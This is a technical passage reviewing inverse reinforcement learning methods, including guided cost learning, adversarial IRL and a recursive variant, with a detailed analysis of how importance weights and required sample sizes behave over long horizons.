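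The network turns the state into 20 or 100 features $y$, and the cost of a step is $\|Ay+b\|^2$ plus a fixed term for torque. In simulation, these costs had between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, too many for a few dozen demonstrations to determine. Finn and colleagues therefore added two penalties to limit which costs the method could learn. One discourages sudden changes in the rate at which the cost rises or falls along a trajectory. The other applies to steps of a demonstration on which the cost rises by more than 1, because an expert heading for a goal should make steady progress. Without the first penalty, the simulated arm failed to insert a peg into a hole. Gleave and Toyer note that the network's form and both penalties make the method particularly well suited to the goal-reaching tasks on which Finn and colleagues tested it.

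### Taking turns

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with a random controller, or with one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run the controller a few times and add the trajectories to the sample set.
3. Update the cost with the gradient above, using every trajectory collected so far.
4. Improve the controller against the new cost, using only the latest trajectories.
5. Return to step 2, and at the end keep both the cost and the controller.

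Step 4 uses a 2014 method by Levine and Abbeel that needs no model of the dynamics in advance. It fits a separate linear model of the dynamics at each time step, computes the best controller for those models with a standard formula, and limits the relative entropy between the new controller and the old one. The limit keeps the controller where the linear models are accurate and prevents it from fitting a poor early cost function too closely.

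The controller minimises its expected cost minus its entropy, and sampling depends on the entropy term. Without it, the controller's best policy in the two-step task for any positive $\theta$ is always to pick $a$, so every new run is $aa$, with a count of 2. If the learner used only these runs, the model's count would exceed the expert's 1.8 whatever the value of $\theta$, so $\theta$ would fall until it turned negative and the policy switched to $b$. With the entropy term, the controller's target is the distribution proportional to $\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))$, which is also the best distribution to sample from.

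Earlier methods solved the whole planning problem before each update of the reward. Guided cost learning needs only a few steps of policy improvement, because the importance weights correct for a controller that is not yet optimal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "lazy policy optimization" and lists it as one of the method's three innovations, along with neural costs and the importance weights.

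### Weights for samples from several controllers

After a few rounds, the sample set contains runs from several controllers. Finn and colleagues treat them as draws from the average of all $k$ distributions, so the factor $1/q(\tau_j)$ becomes

$$z_j = \Big[\frac1k\sum_{\kappa=1}^{k} q_\kappa(\tau_j)\Big]^{-1}$$

Averaging the policies' probabilities keeps rare trajectories from getting enormous weights. Suppose half the runs in the two-step task come from a coin flip and half from a later policy that picks $a$ nine times in ten. The later policy produces $bb$ only 1% of the time, so dividing by its probability alone would give $bb$ a factor of 100. The average probability of $bb$ is 0.13, which gives a factor of 7.7. No trajectory can get a factor above 8, because the coin flip supplies half the runs and produces each trajectory a quarter of the time.

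With small batches, the loss often had no lower bound, because a batch could contain no sampled trajectory as good as the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues added the demonstrations in each batch to its samples. This requires the probability of each demonstration under the unknown process that produced it, so they fitted a single Gaussian to the demonstrated trajectories and used its density instead.

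They checked the weights on a problem with a known answer. A point mass travelled to the origin from several starting positions, and 40 demonstrations came from four known Gaussian trajectory distributions. When the weights used the demonstrations' true densities, the relative entropy between the learned and true distributions, summed over 100 time steps, was 230.66. With the fitted Gaussian it was 272.71. Leaving out either the importance weights or the entropy term gave a similar average trajectory, but the variance was far too high without the weights and zero without the entropy term.

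Finn and colleagues describe the first result as very close to the truth, but it is 2.3 per step, the gap between two bell curves of equal width whose centres are about two standard deviations apart. The result is close only compared with the other versions. The test does support their main claim about the weights, because the spread of the expert's behaviour determines the scale of the cost, just as how often the expert picks $b$ determines $\theta$ in the two-action example. A robot that only had to repeat the average motion would lose little without the weights.

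### The simulated comparison

The main comparison used three tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator: navigating around obstacles in two dimensions, reaching past obstacles with a three-joint arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 10 cm deep with a seven-joint arm. The peg task is the hardest because the controller sets seven torques 20 times a second for five seconds, or 700 choices per run, and because contact with the table changes the dynamics abruptly.

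Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with the relative entropy method and the method of Kalakrishnan and colleagues, which samples near the demonstrations without importance weights. They knew of no other earlier methods that could handle unknown dynamics, and they extended both to neural-network costs. Each of the two methods received a fixed set of samples, either from a controller that explored at random around the starting state or from one fitted to the demonstrations. Guided cost learning collected five new trajectories per round. Each result averages four runs of learning on four test conditions.

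Guided cost learning generally solved harder tasks than its rivals. Giving the rivals more samples generally did not help, which Finn and colleagues attribute to all the samples coming from the same distribution. In theory, more samples from one distribution reduce the error if that distribution covers every trajectory that matters. In these tasks, a fixed controller evidently produced useful trajectories so rarely that even the larger sample sets contained too few.

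The sample counts favoured the older methods because they left out the extra runs those methods needed to turn a learned cost into a controller. The demonstrations, however, favoured guided cost learning, because they came from controllers that Finn and colleagues had trained on the true cost with the same 2014 method that guided cost learning uses in step 4. Its sampling policy could therefore imitate these controllers almost perfectly, which might not be possible with a person's demonstrations.

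### Plates and almonds

The physical tests used a PR2, a research robot with seven-joint arms. In one task, the robot placed a plate gently into a particular slot of a dish rack. Finn and colleagues had first tried to write a cost function by hand, but the resulting motion was so aggressive that it cracked a plate. In the other task, the robot poured almonds from one cup into another and could locate the target cup only through features learned from camera images.

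People demonstrated both tasks by moving the robot's arm, 20 times for the plate and 30 times for the almonds. Finn and colleagues compared their method only with relative entropy, the better of the two alternatives in simulation. Both methods started from a controller that roughly followed the average demonstration, and they used the same type of neural network and the same penalties.

| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy | Guided cost learning: controller from training | Guided cost learning: cost optimised again |
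|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | not tested |

Placing the plate counted as a success if it ended up unbroken and in the correct slot. The pouring score is the share of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions, so the best controller delivered between 12 and 13 almonds and the relative entropy method one or two. Guided cost learning used 90 samples for the plate and 75 and 130 for the two cup positions, while relative entropy used 100 for the plate and 150 for each cup position, so more data can't explain the difference.

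The affine cost used the robot's state directly instead of network features. Neither method succeeded at the pouring task with this cost, so Finn and colleagues concluded that the task needs a more expressive one.

The last column matters most for inverse reinforcement learning, because guided cost learning produces a controller during training, while the relative entropy method produces only a cost, from which a controller must still be derived. The closest like-for-like comparison on the pouring task is therefore 10% against 34%, not 84.7%. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that their learned costs explain complex demonstrations only locally and are hard to optimise again from scratch under new conditions. They suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost in such cases, which is reasonable for learning a skill but does not recover a reward.

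### What the comparison can show

The robot tests isolate the effect of adaptive sampling fairly well, because both methods used the same starting controller, type of cost and penalties, and a similar number of samples. The tests are strong evidence that about 100 runs of one controller are not enough to learn a neural-network cost on a raw robot state.

These results are much weaker evidence against the 2011 method as Boularias and colleagues designed it. That method fits a linear reward on hand-chosen features, and in the ball-in-a-cup task one of those features was success itself. Finn and colleagues ran the method themselves on a cost with thousands of parameters and no hand-chosen features. Their extension is mathematically natural, but it removes the concavity that guaranteed a single optimum. In the only robot test with a simple cost, both methods had a 0% success rate, so it doesn't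 show which is better.

On the robot, all of the competing method's fixed samples came from a controller that followed the average demonstration, and the simulations added only random exploration. A fixed set drawn from several controllers of different quality, weighted by the averaging formula above, might have done better, but neither set of experiments included one. The physical tests also covered only one new plate position and two cup positions.

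### Mixing in the demonstrations

In a second paper from 2016, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, presented the practice of adding demonstrations as a sampling distribution in its own right. Half the trajectories come from the expert's distribution $p$ and half from the sampling policy $q$. The importance weight is then

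$$\frac{\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))}{\frac12\tilde p(\tau)+\frac12 q(\tau)}$$

where $\tilde p$ is a rough estimate of the density of the demonstrations. One possible estimate is the current model, $\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))/Z$. With that choice, the first half of the denominator alone is enough to keep every weight below $2Z$. If the demonstrations really follow the model, the average weight is $Z$, so no trajectory weighs more than twice the average and the expected effective sample size is at least about half the number of trajectories.

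This protection fails if the sampling policy never produces trajectories similar to the demonstrations. Almost all the importance weight then falls on the demonstrations, so the model's average equals the expert's, the gradient vanishes, and learning stops at a cost function that only separates demonstrations from samples.

### Learning a cost by telling demonstrations from samples

The same paper shows that guided cost learning is equivalent to a type of generative adversarial network. These networks train two models against each other. A generator produces artificial samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. If real trajectories have density $p$ and generated ones $q$, the best discriminator outputs $p/(p+q)$. Finn, Christiano and colleagues replace the unknown $p$ with the maximum-entropy model:

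$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\frac1Z\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))}{\frac1Z\exp(-c_\theta(\tau)) + q(\tau)}$$

The log-odds that a trajectory came from the expert are therefore $-c_\theta(\tau)-\ln Z-\ln q(\tau)$. These are the log-odds of an ordinary classifier in which $\ln Z$ is an adjustable constant. In the two-step task with $\theta=\ln 9$ and a coin-flipping sampler, the probability that $aa$ came from the expert is $0.81/(0.81+0.25)$, or about 76%, while for $bb$ it is about 4%. When the sampler matches the expert, the probability is 50% for every trajectory.

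Three equalities connect generative adversarial networks to guided cost learning. First, the value of $Z$ that minimises the classifier's error is the importance-sampling estimate from the half-and-half mixture. Second, at that value, the derivative of the classifier's error with respect to the cost parameters equals the derivative of the maximum-entropy loss. This holds when the current model is used as the estimate $\tilde p$ and the mixture density is treated as a constant during differentiation. Third, the generator's objective, like the controller's in guided cost learning, is the expected cost minus the entropy, plus a constant.

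The paper contains no experiments. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) reported the first test of this adversarial form, which performed poorly. With 50 demonstrations per task, it came close to the expert only on the simplest task, balancing a pendulum. On a simulated four-legged "ant" it scored 461, against 1,538 for the expert and −108 for random behaviour, and on a simulated swimmer it did no better than random. Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator trained on whole trajectories easily overfits and gives the policy a poor learning signal, which fits the stall described above. The test does not show how the original algorithm would have performed, because it used a different policy optimiser and a plain classifier in place of the original weighting.

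Fu and colleagues' own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, classifies single pairs of states and actions instead of trajectories. It learns a score $f_\theta(s,a)$ for each pair and sets the log-odds that the pair came from the expert to $f_\theta(s,a)-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. This has one action probability instead of a product of $H$ of them. With the same number of samples, this version scored 1,239 on the ant. At the optimum, $f_\theta(s,a)$ equals the log-probability that the expert picks $a$ in state $s$. In the two-action example, $f_\theta(a)-f_\theta(b)=\ln 0.9-\ln 0.1\approx2.20$, the same reward weight as before. In general, though, $f_\theta$ mixes the reward with the effects of the environment, so they added a second learned function to absorb those effects.

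Many later methods also replaced explicit importance weights with a classifier. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) still describes this adversarial framework as prone to unstable learning. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses a discriminator on chosen features to learn rewards for written responses, without estimating a partition function.

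### A recursive variant

Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted guided cost learning to demonstrations that arrive one at a time. The logarithm of a sum in the loss prevents this, because a new trajectory changes the contribution of every old one. They replaced it with an upper bound, in which the average of the logarithms takes the place of the logarithm of the average. After dropping terms that do not depend on $\theta$, the loss becomes

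$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[c_\theta(\tau_i^{\text{demo}}) - c_\theta(\tau_i^{\text{samp}})\Big]$$

The method now pairs each demonstration with one new sample and updates the cost once per pair. Each update uses second derivatives to set its step size, much as a Kalman filter revises an estimate after each measurement.

The bound has no importance weights, so it can't be used to learn from a fixed set of samples. In the two-step task, the gradient for $\theta$ is the expert's count minus the plain average count of the samples. For a random sampler this is $1.8-1=0.8$ whatever the value of $\theta$, so $\theta$ keeps growing as long as the sampler stays the same. Learning can converge only if the sampler improves until its average count reaches 1.8. The gap between the bound and the original loss can also be large, because it depends on the range of possible importance weights.

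Ghanem and colleagues compared the methods by the reward they earned, averaged over all training episodes and scaled so that the expert scores 1:

| Task | Guided cost learning | Recursive variant |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.23 | 0.50 |
| Hopper | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Averaging scores over training favours methods that learn quickly, as this one was designed to do. The HalfCheetah results varied so much between runs that the two methods' ranges overlap. Ghanem and colleagues also replaced the policy optimiser in every rival method with a path integral controller, which tries out hundreds or thousands of action sequences before it acts. They tuned the rivals' settings for it, but the scores are for these adapted versions. The controller needs a model or simulator in which to try the sequences, which a learner with unknown dynamics may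 not have. Their method also stores a matrix of second derivatives whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters, so they used networks with at most 128 hidden units.

### The price of new samples

Guided cost learning and the successors that Fu, Ghanem and their colleagues developed all draw new trajectories as the cost function changes. This was practical for the PR2, since 90 runs of five seconds take less than eight minutes of motion. It is harder where a bad trial is dangerous or each run takes hours. It is impossible where the data are already complete, as with a log of human driving, because nobody can record what those drivers would have done under a new sampling policy.

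Some of the 2016 improvements still work with fixed recordings because they need no new runs. An analyst can average the densities of several sampling policies, if those densities are known, and can add the demonstrations to the sample set with an estimated density. But the samples from the recorded policies stay the same while the fitted reward increasingly favors expert behavior.

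## Since 2016: how the weights behave over long horizons

Boularias and colleagues reweight a fixed set of recordings, which represent the model less well as the fitted reward comes to favour behaviour unlike that in the recordings. Longer tasks make this worse. In the two-action example, a thousand 50-step runs of a random agent carry about as much information about the expert as a single run.

### Two sources of uneven weights

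Without discounting, the importance weight of a trajectory is a product with one factor per step:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{U(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\,e^{r_\theta(s_t,a_t)},\qquad r_\theta(s,a)=\sum_i\theta_i f_i(s,a)$$

When the baseline and sampling policies are the same ($U=\pi$), the ratio equals 1, which removes one of the two sources of unevenness in the weights. The exponential remains because it comes from the fitted reward, regardless of the sampling policy.

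In the two-action example, the steps are independent, so the unevenness of the weights is easy to calculate. If the weights are scaled to average 1 and the mean squared weight of a single step is $c$, then the mean squared weight of a whole trajectory is $c^H$, and $N$ trajectories have an effective sample size of about $N/c^H$.

Setting $\theta=0$ isolates the effect of the ratio. With a uniform baseline and a sampling policy that picks $a$ 80% of the time, each $a$ has a weight of 0.625 and each $b$ a weight of 2.5, so $c\approx1.56$. If the sampling policy is also uniform, only the exponential affects the weights. With $\theta=\ln 9$, they are 1.8 and 0.2, and $c=(1.8^2+0.2^2)/2=1.64$. The exponentiated return increases $c$ slightly more here than a clearly mismatched sampling policy does.

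When both are present they can cancel. This is the effective sample size of 1,000 runs of 50 steps as $\theta$ rises towards its solution:

| $\theta$ | How often the model picks $a$ | Uniform sampler | Sampler that picks $a$ 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1,000 | below 1 |
| 0.80 | 69% | 1.2 | 26 |
| 1.39 | 80% | below 1 | 1,000 |
| 2.20 | 90% | below 1 | 48 |

A value below 1 means that one or two runs hold nearly all the weight. The 80% sampler is useless at the start of learning and good at the end, while the reverse is true of the uniform sampler. For a linear reward, only the last row matters, because the estimated dual is concave and has the same maximum whatever path the ascent takes. With a neural-network cost, poor early gradients could lead to a different answer.

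### A thousand runs from different samplers

At the solution, $\theta=\ln 9$, the samplers compare as follows:

| How often the sampler picks $a$ | Mean squared weight per step | Effective sample size, $H=10$ | Effective sample size, $H=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.64 | 7 | below 1 |
| 80% | 1.06 | 545 | 48 |
| 90% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 1.82 | 2.5 | below 1 |

With the uniform sampler at $H=50$, the best of 1,000 random runs typically contains about 36 choices of $a$. Each additional $a$ multiplies a run's weight by 9, so that run usually holds more than half the total weight, and the self-normalised estimate of the model's count comes out near 36 instead of the true value of 45.

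The last row shows that a sampler can be too good at the task. A policy that picks $a$ 99% of the time earns more reward than the expert, but it produces $b$ only a tenth as often as it should, so each $b$ gets a weight of 10. By this measure, the policy is worse than random behaviour.

The sampler must match the expert more closely as the horizon grows, with a tolerance that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the horizon. To keep the effective sample size at or above half the number of runs, the sampler must pick $a$ between about 86% and 93% of the time at $H=50$. At $H=500$ it must come within about one percentage point of the expert's 90%. Guided cost learning retrains its sampler to keep it close.

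### How many samples are enough

The mean squared weight is only one way to measure the problem. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed that, in a fairly general setting, about $e^L$ samples are necessary and sufficient, where $L$ is the relative entropy of the target distribution with respect to the sampling distribution.

Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the two probabilities, the importance weight scaled to average 1. $L$ is the average of $\ln\rho$ over draws from the target. If the sample size is $n=e^{L+t}$, the expected error in the estimated average of a quantity $f$ is at most

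$$\|f\|\left(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{\Pr\left(\ln\rho > L+t/2\right)}\right)$$

where $\|f\|$ is the root mean square of $f$ under the target. If $n=e^{L-t}$, some averages come out badly wrong with high probability. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved a similar result for self-normalised estimates and another for partition functions.

A typical draw from the target has importance weight $\rho\approx e^L$, so the sampler produces trajectories like it about $e^L$ times less often than the target does. At $H=50$, a typical run of the fitted model contains 45 choices of $a$ and 5 of $b$, and its weight is $1.8^{45}\times0.2^5\approx e^{18.4}$, so about $10^8$ random runs are needed.

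One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, which uses two binomial distributions, is the two-action example in different notation. The relative entropy per step is $0.9\ln1.8+0.1\ln0.2\approx0.368$, so the number of runs required grows by about 44% with every step. At $H=50$ the standard deviation of $\ln\rho$ is about 4.7, so the transition is spread over a range from about a million to ten billion runs. Chatterjee and Diaconis also say that they did not try to find the best error bounds for practitioners.

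A thousand runs fall short of the threshold by a factor of about $e^{11.5}$. With a shortfall this large, their theorem implies a probability of at least 99.7% that the reweighted sample contains no run with more than 42 choices of $a$, although the model exceeds 42 in 88% of its runs. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) extends the analysis to sample sizes below the requirement. In the two-action example, the estimated count rises from about 36 with a thousand random runs to 40 with a million and 43 with a hundred million. The error is mostly in one direction, so getting similar answers from new samples of the same size does not show that the estimate is accurate.

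### Two measures that disagree

The mean squared weight also gives a sample size, and it is often much larger:

| How often the sampler picks $a$ | Runs needed at $H=50$ by relative entropy | Mean squared weight at $H=50$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10^8$ | $5.5\times10^{10}$ |
| 80% | 6 | 21 |
| 99% | 1,400 | $10^{13}$ |

Relative entropy and the mean squared weight rank the uniform and the 99% samplers in opposite orders. With 1,000 runs, the 99% sampler typically gives an estimated count of about 47, which is off by two, while the uniform sampler is off by nine. Relative entropy predicts this difference better. The mean squared weight of the 99% sampler comes mostly from runs in which more than half the choices are $b$. The model almost never produces such runs, so missing them hardly affects the estimate.

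*Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) restates the relative entropy result and acknowledges that a conservative user might still prefer to minimise the variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest choosing a sampler by relative entropy. When the log is fixed, the user usually has to choose between subsets of recordings, and relative entropy is a better guide than variance to which subset gives a usable estimate.

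But neither sampler is good enough to fit a reward. The expert's count of $a$ is 45. Every run in the uniform sample has a lower count, so $\theta$ rises without limit. In about six out of seven samples from the 99% policy, every run has a count of at least 46, so $\theta$ falls without limit and the method learns that $a$ is bad.

Fitting can fail even when the theorem's requirement is met. At $H=10$, the relative entropy is 3.7, so about 40 random runs should be enough. But about 38% of the time, even 1,000 random runs include none with ten $a$'s. The estimated count then cannot exceed 9, which is the expert's count, and $\theta$ again grows without limit. The theorem concerns averages at a given $\theta$, where missing the runs with ten $a$'s lowers the estimate only from 9 to about 8.5.

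### The fitted dual as a sample-size estimate

When the baseline and sampling policies are the same, the relative entropy that Boularias and colleagues minimise also determines the number of samples needed. Their method therefore picks the distribution that the recordings can represent with the fewest samples, among all those that match the expert's feature counts. By the duality result, the maximum of the dual is the logarithm of that number. This maximum was 0.736 in the two-step task, or about two samples, and is 18.4 at $H=50$.

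Margins reduce the number of runs needed because they let the model stay closer to the baseline. If the model only has to pick $a$ 85% of the time, the relative entropy at $H=50$ falls from 18.4 to 13.5, and the number of runs needed falls from $10^8$ to about 750,000. The drawback is that the reward weight is smaller.

A longer horizon increases the number of runs needed only if it adds steps where the model departs from the sampling policy. If the expert in the two-action example differed from a random agent at only 5 of the 50 steps, the relative entropy would be 1.8 and about six runs would be enough. So a long drive on an empty motorway may need fewer recordings than a short drive through a junction.

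Small differences between the model and the sampler still add up over a long run. Researchers tested guided cost learning on a peg-insertion task in which each run involves 700 torque choices. A hundred runs can represent a model whose relative entropy to the sampler is up to about $\ln 100\approx4.6$. If the torques are Gaussian and the model differs from the sampler only in the mean torques, an average shift of 0.11 standard deviations per torque is enough to reach that limit. This helps explain why larger fixed sample sets generally didn't help the older methods.

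This makes the 2011 gridworld result more surprising. Ten random runs can represent a relative entropy of up to about 2.3, but a model that reached the goal in every run would have a relative entropy of at least 3.2, because a random agent reaches the goal in at most 4% of runs. This gap supports the explanation that the method learned the value of the goal without estimating the model's feature counts accurately.

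However, an analyst can't read the requirement directly off a fit. If the expert's counts lie within the range of the sample, the dual estimated from $N$ recordings is the relative entropy of the reweighted sample with respect to the unweighted one, which is at most $\ln N$. With 1,000 runs, that limit is about 6.9, so the estimate can't be 18.4. If the counts lie outside the range, the estimate is infinite. A value close to $\ln N$ is a warning that the sample may be too small, but a lower value doesn't prove that it is large enough.

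### Signs that a sample is too small

Chatterjee and Diaconis expect the same weakness in any check that is itself an importance-sampling estimate. They proved it for a common check that estimates the variance from the weighted samples and stops sampling when the estimate is small. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the check will probably have been passed, even though the required sample size can be arbitrarily large. In their example, the target is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the samples come from a fair coin. The estimated error stayed fairly small for sample sizes from one to a million and did not reflect the actual error.

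They propose instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting a sample if this average is below a threshold such as 0.01. This test correctly rejects the uniform sample at $H=50$, where one run usually holds more than half the weight. It also rejects 1,000 runs of the 80% sampler, whose largest weight is about 8% of the total. Those runs estimate the count to within about 0.4, so a threshold of 0.01 is strict.

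The effective sample size is a self-normalised version of the variance check. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect, but have not proved, that such versions have the same fault. Their own check can also fail. If half of the target's probability is on a single outcome that the sampler almost never produces, the weights in the sample look equal but the estimate is wrong.

### Weighting each step by its past

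Off-policy evaluation faces a similar problem. It estimates how much reward a known target policy would earn, using recordings of another policy. The weight of a trajectory is the product of the ratios between the two policies' action probabilities. The variance of this product grows exponentially with the horizon, which *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) calls the "curse of horizon". Researchers have developed several remedies, some of which carry over to learning rewards.

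The earliest remedy uses the fact that an action cannot affect earlier rewards. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step. The estimator remains unbiased because, given the past, the later ratios average exactly 1. The paper also gives a self-normalised version.

Most of the gain is in the early steps. In the two-action example, the weight on the reward at step $t$ has a mean square of $1.64^t$ instead of $1.64^{50}$. The tenth reward has an effective sample size of 7 out of 1,000, and the fiftieth has the same effective sample size as before.

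This doesn't carry over directly to the relative entropy model, because its weights contain the exponentiated return. The weight that belongs to a feature at step $t$ is the average of the whole weight given the first $t$ steps:

$$\left[\prod_{j=1}^{t}\frac{U(a_j\mid s_j)}{\pi(a_j\mid s_j)}\,e^{r_\theta(s_j,a_j)}\right]G_t(s_t,a_t),\qquad G_t(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_U\left[\exp\Big(\sum_{j>t} r_\theta(s_j,a_j)\Big)\,\Big|\,s_t,a_t\right]$$

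Future policy ratios average 1 because action probabilities sum to 1 in every state. Future exponentiated rewards average $G_t$, which is larger in states that lead to high rewards. $G_t$ is a version of Ziebart and colleagues' partial partition function, and it changes whenever $\theta$ does.

Without $G_t$, the model would ignore rewards that come after a choice. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, neither of which earns anything, and then collects a reward of $\ln 9$ behind the left door or nothing behind the right. Under a uniform baseline, the model with $G_t$ gives the left door a probability of 90%. If the weight includes only past rewards, both doors get the same weight and the estimate is 50%.

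The two-action example is an exception. Its choices don't affect the future, so $G_t$ is the same after $a$ and $b$ and cancels. Each step then needs only its own factor, and 1,000 random runs have an effective sample size of about 610 at every step, however long the task. Someone who knows that the steps are independent can learn $\theta$ accurately from recordings that would otherwise be useless.

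### Weighting states instead of histories

A cleverer estimator can't always avoid the products. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, considered tasks in which the state is the whole history, so no two different histories ever meet. They proved that the variance of any unbiased estimate from one trajectory is at least

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[W_k^2\,\sigma_{k+1}^2\big]$$

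Here $W_k$ is the product of the policy ratios over the first $k$ steps, and $\sigma_{k+1}^2$ is the variance of the next state's value due to chance. The squared products can grow exponentially, but they matter only where chance affects future reward. If nothing after the starting state is random, all later terms are zero.

Jiang and Li propose an estimator that reaches this bound, but only if its estimate of the value of every state and action is perfect. It predicts the reward with an approximate value function and uses the ratios only to correct the prediction's errors. On a simulated car climbing a hill over 100 steps, it beat ordinary importance sampling in every setting they tried, even with an imperfect value function.

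The bound applies to reward learning if the model is a policy, as in the causal entropy method, because estimating a feature's average under that policy is off-policy evaluation with the feature in place of the reward. The bound doesn't formally cover the 2011 method, whose model need not be a policy and whose self-normalised estimate is biased. Chatterjee and Diaconis's result applies to that method instead.

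When different histories can lead to the same state, the bound is lower. Jiang and Li show that a single ratio of how often the two policies visit a state and action then replaces the product of ratios. In the two-action example, this reduces the mean square at the last step from $1.64^{50}$ to 1.64.

Liu and colleagues turned this into an estimator. Their motivating example is a ring of states on which the sampling policy mostly moves one way and the target policy mostly moves the other way. The products of ratios vary enormously, but both policies visit every state equally often, so the weight is just the ratio for the current action.

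In general, nobody knows the ratio of visits, $w(s)$, and has to infer it from the recordings. Liu and colleagues use the fact that, in a task that goes on indefinitely, arrivals at a state must balance the time spent there. The correct $w$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(w(s)\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-w(s')\Big)g(s')\right]=0$$

for every test function $g$ of the next state $s'$, where the average runs over recorded transitions. Their algorithm looks for the $w$ that violates this least for the worst $g$. The unknown dynamics enter only through the recordings.

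On a taxi simulator with 2,000 states, this method did almost as well as running the target policy directly. It improved as the recorded trajectories got longer, while ordinary importance sampling got worse. A pendulum and a traffic-light simulator gave similar results. The taxi test was easy in one respect, because the target policy came from 1,000 iterations of learning and the sampling policy mixed it with one from 950 iterations.

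Researchers are still developing this idea. *Average-DICE* (2025) estimates the ratio by regression and reports stable evaluations on discrete and continuous tasks. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) gives a discounted version of the balance equation and assumes that the recordings cover everything the target policy does. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) sets the ratio to zero where there are no data, which prevents extrapolation. All three need a target policy to correct towards, and in inverse reinforcement learning that target changes with every update of $\theta$.

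The policy search of Peters and colleagues, which inspired the 2011 method, suggests how to learn both together. Let $q(s,a)$ be the recorded distribution of states and actions. Look for the distribution $p(s,a)$ nearest to $q$ that matches the expert's average features per step and balances arrivals and departures in every state. The solution is

$$p(s,a)\propto q(s,a)\exp\Big(r_\theta(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')V(s')-V(s)\Big)$$

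where $V$ holds the multipliers of the balance constraints. The weight now covers a single step. In the two-action example, 1,000 random runs of 50 steps supply 50,000 steps with an effective sample size of about 30,000. A log in which half the agents always pick $a$ and half always pick $b$ gives $\theta=\ln 9$, where weights on whole trajectories gave $\ln 3$.

The saving has drawbacks. The learner must fit $V$ along with $\theta$, and the recorded visits now serve as the baseline. The state must also contain everything that affects the future and the reward, so a feature such as whether the car has ever left the road requires a larger state. Averaging over next states is also difficult. If a learner instead puts the one recorded next state into the exponent, lucky transitions get extra weight, as they do in the trajectory model.

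### Capping and flattening the weights

The simplest remedies change the weights directly. *Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces* (2023) lists several methods, including Tree Backup and Retrace, that cut the policy ratios at each step to reduce variance. Precup and colleagues introduced Tree Backup, which doesn't need the sampling policy's probabilities, and proved that it converges to the right values as long as the recordings keep visiting every state and action. The cuts don't prevent this because Tree Backup replaces what they remove with its current value estimates, which improve as it learns. The 2011 method has no value estimates to use as a replacement, so cutting a weight changes its answer.

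Whether that is worthwhile depends on the sample. For 1,000 runs of the 80% sampler at $H=50$, with the weights scaled to average 1, capping them has approximately these effects on the estimated count of 45:

| Largest weight allowed | Average error | Random error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | less than 0.1 too low | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 70 | 0.1 too low | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.5 too low | 0.2 | 0.5 |

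A loose cap on the weights helps a little, but a tight cap adds more systematic error than the random error it removes. Capping makes the uniform sampler's estimate worse. That sampler's error is mostly bias, and capping reduces variance. If no run may hold more than a tenth of the total weight, the estimate can't exceed the average of the ten best runs, which is about 34. The uncapped estimate was 36, and the true value is 45.

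Cutting the recordings into shorter pieces is another option. A thousand runs of 50 steps make 5,000 pieces of 10 steps, with an effective sample size of about 36 under uniform sampling. This does no harm in the two-action example. In a task where actions pay off later, a piece may end before the reward arrives, and Liu and colleagues warn that truncation often leads to bias that is hard to control.

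Tempering raises every weight to a power $\kappa$ below 1. If the baseline and sampling policies coincide, this doesn't change the quality of the estimate. The weights become $\exp(\kappa\sum_i\theta_i f_i^\tau)$, so without margins the fit makes $\theta$ larger by a factor of $1/\kappa$. In the two-action example, $\kappa=0.5$ gives $\theta=4.4$ instead of 2.2, and the final weights are as uneven as before.

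Tempering only the policy ratio changes the baseline. With a uniform baseline and the 80% sampler, $\theta$ is 2.20 for $\kappa=1$, 1.50 for $\kappa=0.5$ and 0.81 for $\kappa=0$, which is the same as leaving the ratio out. Tempering distorts $\theta$ without raising the effective sample size, which is 48 at the solution in all three cases because the samples are the same and the fitted model matches the expert each time.

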